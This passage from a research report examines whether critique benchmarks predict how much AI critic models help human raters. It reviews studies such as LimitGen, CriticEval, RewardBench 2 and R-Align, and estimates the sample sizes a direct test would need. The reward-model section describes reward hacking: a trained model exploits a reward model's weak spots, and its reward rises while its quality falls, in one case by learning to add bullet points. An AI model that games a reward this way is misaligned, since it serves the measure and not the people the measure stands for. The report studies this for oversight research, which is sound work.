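Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude model that graded the descriptions could favour certain styles of explanation. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because the same judge ranked o3-mini first in mathematics. O3-mini also came last of the five when the task was only to label each legal sentence correct or flawed, which can be scored without a judge.

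Scores may carry over less well to law because lawyers disagree about what counts as a flaw. After allowing for chance, agreement between reviewers was lower for law (0.51 to 0.53) than for surgery (0.58) or Lojban (0.66). When another legal expert did the models' task, their description of the error matched the reviewers' for only 59% of the flawed sentences. But clinicians often disagreed about the medical exam questions too, and the model ranking still carried over to those perfectly. Another possible explanation is that o3-mini's training concentrated on mathematics and code, although these results can't show that.

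Even the law questions have two options and an official answer. Answering them is less mechanical than doing a calculation, but the results don't show how these models would rank on advice or a research review.

### Planted and natural flaws in research papers

Research papers are closer to fully open-ended work. A paper can have many weaknesses, reviewers rarely agree on all of them, and some of the worst are things the researchers didn't do. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes LimitGen, a benchmark that tests how well models find the limitations of papers about AI. It has one set of planted limitations and one set that human reviewers wrote.

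For the planted set, the team started with 500 papers on language processing. Annotators chose kinds of limitation that suited each paper, and GPT-4o rewrote the relevant sections to introduce them. It might remove a comparison with an established method, replace a dataset with an unsuitable one, or cut an experiment showing what one component contributes. This produced 1,000 examples, each with a short description of the limitation. People checked all of them and revised 112.

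As with an inserted bug, a judge only has to decide whether the critic identified a known kind of flaw. Two experts who judged the same 50 outputs agreed closely, at 0.83 after allowing for chance. Xu and colleagues left out poor-quality papers to make sure the planted flaw was the most serious of its kind. This makes the test clean, but ordinary reviewers also have to deal with papers where the biggest problem is hard to single out from several others.

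The second set has 1,000 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The reviewers' comments can't serve as a complete list of limitations, because a model may raise a valid one that no reviewer mentioned. Experts therefore rate each limitation from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the paper, soundness and importance. They first rate it without seeing the reviewers' comments, then adjust their ratings if the comments reveal something they missed. The experts agreed somewhat less on these ratings (0.72 to 0.77) than on the planted flaws, but still quite well, so scores for open-ended critiques can be fairly consistent.

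The two sets allow a direct comparison of critics' rankings on planted flaws and on flaws that reviewers raised. As with CriticGPT's inserted bugs, there are reasons to expect the rankings to differ. A section with something cut out may read oddly and could give the flaw away, whereas a paper whose researchers never thought of an experiment has no such gap. The reviewer set has a different bias, because GPT-4o removed comments that were under 20 words or had no substantive suggestion. This would exclude a comment saying only that a proof was wrong. In both sets, the model is told which aspect of the paper to examine, so the task doesn't test whether it would look there unprompted.

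LimitGen also shows that a critic needs knowledge from outside the text. To notice a missing comparison, it has to know which methods a researcher should have compared. Xu and colleagues report that letting models search for related papers helped them identify limitations and made their feedback more concrete, though the feedback still wasn't constructive and actionable enough. Checking a step in a proof usually requires no such search, so a mathematics score is weak evidence of this skill.

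### What models and reviewers emphasise

A critic could find real limitations and still concentrate on the wrong ones. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and language-model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. They split each review into weaknesses and questions, then classified each one by its topic, how it was argued and what response it invited.

The human reviewers paid more attention to scientific framing, such as a paper's assumptions and contribution, and more often asked questions that suggested improvements. The models explained more, connected more parts of the paper and argued more explicitly. On a sample of 600 papers, the researchers tried a prompt that told the model to focus on expert reviewers' concerns, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supported the claims. This narrowed some of the gaps but mostly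 strengthened the models' existing tendencies.

The study classifies the points without checking whether they are right, so it doesn't show which reviews are better. The difference in emphasis might help assisted rating. Reviewers who already think about a paper's contribution may gain more from a critic that connects details across sections, because it is more likely to find what they miss. But a rater who relied on the critic to decide what mattered could give too little weight to a weak central idea. A benchmark that rewards explicit, well-connected arguments would give high scores for what models already do readily and might not detect a critic's neglect of the central idea.

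An experiment by Thakkar and colleagues at the same conference tested how reviewers use a model's feedback. Yang and colleagues, who cite the experiment, report that the feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. This is evidence that feedback can improve the critiques people write, but neither outcome measures how many errors the reviewers found in the papers. A reviewer could replace "the experiments are weak" with a request for a particular comparison, which would help the paper's authors, without having noticed anything new.

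### The case for general ability

Mathematics scores could predict usefulness on open-ended work even if the tasks have little in common. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a high mathematics score may simply indicate a capable model, which would also write better critiques of summaries. The correlations of about 0.9 across all 35 models support this, as does the effect of size. Marks rose from 2.76 to 3.32 to 4.50 on mathematics and code, and from 5.04 to 5.80 to 6.64 on chat, across the 7-billion, 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. CriticGPT's success in flagging problems outside code, despite training almost entirely on code, is further evidence.

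There is also some evidence that open-ended critiques with higher scores are more useful, at least to other models. In an experiment in *CriticEval*, Llama-2-70B used critiques to revise answers. On open-ended tasks, its revisions scored 5.54 with its own critiques, 6.32 with those of the higher-scoring InternLM2-20B, and 7.11 with critiques that people had checked. The order was the same when InternLM2-20B revised the answers, but its revisions scored only 0.09 higher with its own critiques than with Llama's.

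A simple model shows why general ability can distinguish weak critics from strong ones but not rank similar ones. Suppose a critic's mathematics score is its general ability plus a part specific to mathematics, and its open-ended score is the same general ability plus a separate part specific to open-ended work. If the two specific parts are independent and vary equally, then

correlation between the scores = G / (G + S)

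where G is the variance of general ability among the critics being compared and S is the variance of each specific part. In a mixed group, general ability might have a standard deviation of 2 and each specific part a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among the leading critics, general ability might vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

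If all these quantities follow a bell curve, the critic with the higher mathematics score also has the higher open-ended score in about 80% of pairs from the mixed group, but in only 56% of pairs from the leading group, where chance would give 50%. The benchmark is the same in both cases, but the critics in the leading group are more alike in the one respect that made mathematics a useful guide.

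The numbers in this example are invented, but CriticEval's results follow a similar pattern, with strong correlations across the whole range and weaker, less stable ones within narrow bands. Developers usually choose between a few leading models, so the correlations within narrow bands are more relevant to them.

Training a model specifically to write critiques can also weaken the link between scores. CriticEval includes two such critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, both versions of Llama-2-13B trained on critiques by GPT-4. The table compares their scores with those of the ordinary Llama-2-13B chat model.

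| Task | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Auto-J | UltraCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 2.06 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| Chat | 4.26 | 5.75 | 5.82 |
| Summaries | 4.36 | 5.59 | 6.36 |
| Translation | 4.52 | 3.58 | 2.43 |
| Harmlessness | 6.50 | 4.96 | 4.22 |

Both critics did better than the chat model on mathematics, code, chat and summaries, but worse on translation and harmlessness. The comparison is approximate because the chat model had additional training of its own. Still, the gain of more than a point on mathematics and code did not carry over to critiques of translations.

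Developers now train critics on step-by-step mathematics, as in the DeepCritic experiment described earlier. Recchia and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether such training helps models find errors in medicine, law or biology. If it mostly improves skills specific to mathematics, a specialised critic could score higher than a general one on ProcessBench but still be worse at critiquing a summary. A mathematics score therefore tells us more about how well a general-purpose model will critique open-ended work than about how well a critic trained for mathematics will.

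## How to test a critique benchmark against rater results

A brief search found no study that scores several critics on a benchmark and also measures how much each one helps raters. The closest is the 2022 summary study, in which Saunders and colleagues compared people who saw one model's critiques with people who saw none. CodeReviewBench ranked 11 tools in two ways, but neither ranking measures how many errors developers caught because of a tool. Researchers could run the missing study with ordinary methods, though its size is the main obstacle.

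### The missing study

The test would need a dozen or more critics scored on the same benchmark. Every critic would review the same new answers, drawn from the kind of work developers want critics for, and researchers would randomly assign each rater to one critic or to none. If the critics reviewed different answers, one could seem more helpful just because its answers had easier errors.

The test should include answers with natural errors and enough correct answers to count false alarms. A realistic error rate would require many ratings, because if one answer in ten has an error, raters have to judge ten answers for each chance to catch one. For the main comparison, the researchers could choose answers so that perhaps a third have errors. They could then repeat it on a smaller scale with few errors, to check that the critics rank in the same order when raters are less alert.

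Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in a set of answers. Experts with far more time than the raters could compile a list, then judge any other flaws the raters report, without knowing which critic each rater had. If they didn't judge those reports, a critic that found an error the experts had missed would get no credit for it.

Each critic's uplift is its raters' catch rate minus the catch rate of the unaided group. Because the same unaided rate is subtracted for every critic, it doesn't affect how well benchmark scores correlate with uplift. The researchers still need the unaided group to find out whether the critics help at all and which errors people miss. They can then calculate m, each critic's recall on those missed errors. If benchmark scores predicted m well but uplift badly, the benchmark would be measuring the right errors, and the poor prediction of uplift would come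 from how raters respond to the critiques.

The deference baseline is the result of simply following the critic. Researchers can compute it without raters by applying a rule fixed in advance, such as rejecting any answer in which the critic reports a serious flaw. They should report missed errors and wrongly rejected answers separately, for this baseline and for every group of raters.

A comparison of critics from different developers would be fairer with raters from outside the groups that wrote the critics' training data. In the 2022 study, the critic was trained on data written by the same pool of people who later used it. Such a critic may mostly point out flaws that these people already notice, or it may write in a way they find easy to follow. The raters should also work for weeks rather than an hour, since DeepMind's fact-checkers no longer benefited from the assistant once they had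 practised.

### How many critics and how many judgments

A correlation across a handful of critics says very little. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r from n critics is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then convert the ends of the interval back. Suppose five critics give a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark score and uplift. Then z is 1.10, its standard error is 0.71, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.99. The benchmark could be nearly perfect, or it could rank critics slightly backwards. With twelve critics, the interval narrows to about 0.42 to 0.94.

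Noise in the two measurements also makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation across critics that reflects real differences between them. On average,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the uplift)

A benchmark with thousands of items might have a reliability of 0.9, while rater results might have a reliability of only 0.4. A true correlation of 0.8 would then be measured as about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48. With twelve critics, the confidence interval around 0.48 includes zero, so a benchmark that predicts rater results well could easily appear not to predict them.

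Rater results are noisy because each judgment of a flawed answer is either a catch or a miss. To have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments for each critic has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Twelve critics would require 18,720 judgments of flawed answers, or about 3,100 hours if each judgment takes the ten minutes that people need to evaluate a summary. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, which they aren't when one person makes many of them. If each rater makes 20 judgments and any two by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

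But testing a benchmark can take much less rater data than separating two similar critics. The table below assumes a true correlation of 0.8, a benchmark reliability of 0.9, and true catch rates that vary across critics with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the earlier example, where raters caught 60% of errors on their own and accepted 90% of valid critiques, a standard deviation of about 8 points in m would produce that 3-point standard deviation in catch rates.

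| Judgments per critic | Reliability of rater results | Expected correlation | Critics needed for an 80% chance of detecting it | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 32 | 5,920 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 1,560 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 14 | 21,840 |

Spreading the judgments over more critics cuts the total number needed by almost three-quarters, but leaves the uplift from any single critic very uncertain. Finding 32 different critics could be hard. Researchers could create more by changing the instructions or settings of a few models, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT's length modifier, but 32 versions of one model would provide less evidence than 32 separate models. Adding weak critics would raise the correlation without helping a developer choose among the strongest, so researchers should also report the correlation for the strongest critics alone.

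### What happened when researchers tested reward-model benchmarks

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training so that human raters don't have to judge each one. Developers pick reward models by their benchmark scores, but their goal is a better model at the end of training, which is slow and expensive to measure. Critique benchmarks similarly stand in for a harder measurement, how much a critic helps human raters. The main difference is that researchers have already checked several reward-model benchmarks against the quality of the trained model.

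In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred example and a lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The team then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes.

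Training with the best reward model raised the model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, while training with four of the nine lowered it slightly. The most useful predictor was how often a reward model agreed with people about which of two answers was better. The new benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results, and a version that gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a model in training can exploit any weak area of the reward model. If developers train a model on ratings that people make with a critic's help, the model could likewise exploit any type of error that the critic overlooks.

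Other scores predicted the outcome poorly. One measured how closely a reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots matched people's ranking, and it had almost no correlation with the outcome. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with it. The team had deliberately chosen reward models that scored high on RewardBench, so this shows only that the benchmark couldn't rank the top models.

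Even the successful result is uncertain. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.77 across nine models has an interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also tried 12 metrics in 12 domains, and the best of so many will look better than it is. With only nine data points, a single model can also change a correlation substantially. One of the simpler scores, a reward model's average accuracy at picking correct answers over incorrect ones, has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, calculated from the published figures. Without the top reward model, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

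Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested a newer benchmark on far more reward models and on two uses. In the simpler use, a language model writes 16 answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked. The correlation is strong, but the reward models varied widely in quality and some were variants the team had trained.

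The other use was training, which the team tested by training the same starting model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The benchmark could roughly identify the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, as long as they suited the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, so some of the benchmark's top scorers helped little. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted how well reward models picked answers, but were poor predictors of training results.

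Picking one answer from 16 is almost the same task as the benchmark, which asks for the one correct answer out of four. Training is different because another system changes in response to the scores. Deferring to a critic resembles picking an answer, while giving its critiques to a rater resembles training. If the comparison holds, a critique benchmark should predict the deference baseline better than it predicts assisted catch rates. The best critic may also depend on who is using it, which a study with only one kind of rater could not show.

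Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which makes them more like critics. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the same model trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

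The benchmarks had checked only which answer each reward model chose. Lai and colleagues compared the models' written reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model prefers the kinder reply because that reply uses bullet points. A model trained on this preference could learn to add bullet points rather than to be kind.

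The result supports scoring a critic's explanations as well as its verdicts, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, was from the same family as the better reward model, and the findings in *RewardBench 2* suggest that this alone could have helped.

Prediction seems to be harder where the right answer depends on the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their usefulness for picking answers, and 0.37 with the results of PPO training. These values appear to come from just six reward models, so they are very imprecise. Another measure, which gives most weight to the top places, put the agreement between the same rankings at 0.92 and 0.93. Because the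 result can depend so heavily on the measure, anyone testing a critique benchmark should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### Weaker models in place of raters

Researchers could avoid most of the cost by replacing the raters with a language model weaker than the critic. The model would judge every answer with and without each critic's help, and the difference in its accuracy would measure how much the critic helps the model. It could judge thousands of answers with dozens of critics in a day.

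This would test whether the recipient uses a critique, which a standalone score doesn't measure, because models also fail to use good critiques. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares ways of having one model review another's work on hard mathematics problems. In one arrangement, the reviewer's objections were more often right, but the solver changed its next answer far less often after a useful critique, and so corrected fewer mistakes. The results suggest that placing a critique more directly in the solver's working context helps the solver respond to it, though they don't isolate the cause. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics trained to imitate a stronger model's critiques became much more accurate at judging solutions, but their feedback did not become correspondingly more useful to the model revising those solutions.

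However, a stand-in and people miss different errors, so a critic's m can differ between them. Suppose people and the stand-in each miss 40 of 100 errors, but only 20 of these are the same. A critic that finds 30 of the 40 errors the stand-in misses has an m of 0.75 for the stand-in. It could find anywhere from 10 to 40 of the errors people miss, giving an m for people between 0.25 and 1.

The debate experiments by Khan and colleagues suggested that people and models also differ in what persuades them. Training the stand-in model on records of real raters might narrow the gap, as similar training did for the ChatBench simulator, but those records would first have to come from a study with people.

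Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose fixed benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick tests while developers refine a system, and real participants when it is close to release. They warn that current simulated users probably don't show enough of people's biases, fatigue and variety. This matters for testing critics because a model can read its thousandth critique as thoroughly as its first. Burying one serious objection among seven trivial ones would therefore reduce a critic's measured helpfulness less with simulated users than with people.

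A model judge could still help researchers choose which critics to test with people. They should include a few that it ranked low, to check whether it rejects critics that people find useful.

### Measuring the information a critic adds

Another approach uses real people's judgments but doesn't require anyone to work with the critic. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much a model's output could improve on what people already decide without it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how people's judgments and the model's output relate to the truth. The added information is

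R(people's judgments and the model's output) − R(people's judgments alone)

where R is the average payoff that the ideal decision-maker would get from that evidence. The payoff can be one point per correct verdict, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others.

To apply this to a critic, suppose there are 200 answers, half of them flawed. Raters working alone reject 60 of the flawed answers and 10 of the sound ones, so they get 150 verdicts right. The critic then reviews the same answers, and the researchers sort the answers into four groups.

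| Rater's verdict alone | Critic | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Better verdict for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Claims a flaw | 40 | 3 | Reject |
| Reject | Finds nothing | 20 | 7 | Reject |
| Accept | Claims a flaw | 30 | 9 | Reject |
| Accept | Finds nothing | 10 | 81 | Accept |

The ideal decision-maker overrules the raters only in the third group, which corrects 30 wrong verdicts and reverses 9 correct ones. The critic therefore raises the number of correct verdicts by 21, from 150 to 171, or 10.5 percentage points. A benchmark that scored the critic's verdicts would record only that the critic flagged 70 flawed answers and 12 sound ones, not that raters had accepted 30 of those flawed answers.

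Researchers need to collect the unaided judgments only once, and can then score any number of critics on the same answers. Guo and colleagues used a similar method on chest X-rays, comparing five image models with radiologists' existing reports. Every model added at least 20% of the available information, and one added more than the others however the team weighed missed diagnoses against false ones. Nobody then tested whether radiologists would do better with that model.

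The calculation needs a known right answer for every item, which open-ended tasks often lack. It also assumes that people make ideal use of the information, and they fall far short of that. In a deepfake-detection dataset from more than 5,000 people, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information and people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

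Guo and colleagues also checked whether added information tracked actual improvement. They used an existing dataset that covers four tasks and 1,088 people, who made predictions before and after seeing a model's advice.

| Task | Added information | Actual reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Both columns use mean squared error. The evidence is thin for the paper's conclusion that added information predicts improvement. The correlation is about 0.69, but with four tasks its interval runs from roughly −0.81 to 0.99. Of the two tasks with the least added information, the one with less showed the larger improvement. The paper also compares tasks, whereas a developer needs to compare critics on one task. People's error fell by only 12% (Census) to 37% (Cities) of the added information.

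The team's randomised experiment is a better test because it compares two models on the same task. Its 421 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The two models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first used two features that the team had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The first model could therefore add more, 4.6 points compared with 2.0 for the second.

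| What participants saw | Error reduction, more added information | Error reduction, less added information |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Prediction and standard explanation | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| The same, with the model's new information highlighted | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |
| All participants | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |

The difference between the two models was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple comparisons). The model with more to add was clearly better only when the display highlighted where its new information came from. Without the highlights, it did slightly worse, but the differences could be due to chance.

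So a critic with more to add may need to show raters which of its points they are likely to have missed. A developer can't tell from the measure whether raters will use those points. A direct study of a dozen critics could settle how much that matters with almost no extra work, because its unaided group would supply the judgments needed to calculate each critic's added information. The researchers could then compare how well that measure, a weaker model's uplift and the benchmark score predict the same rater results.
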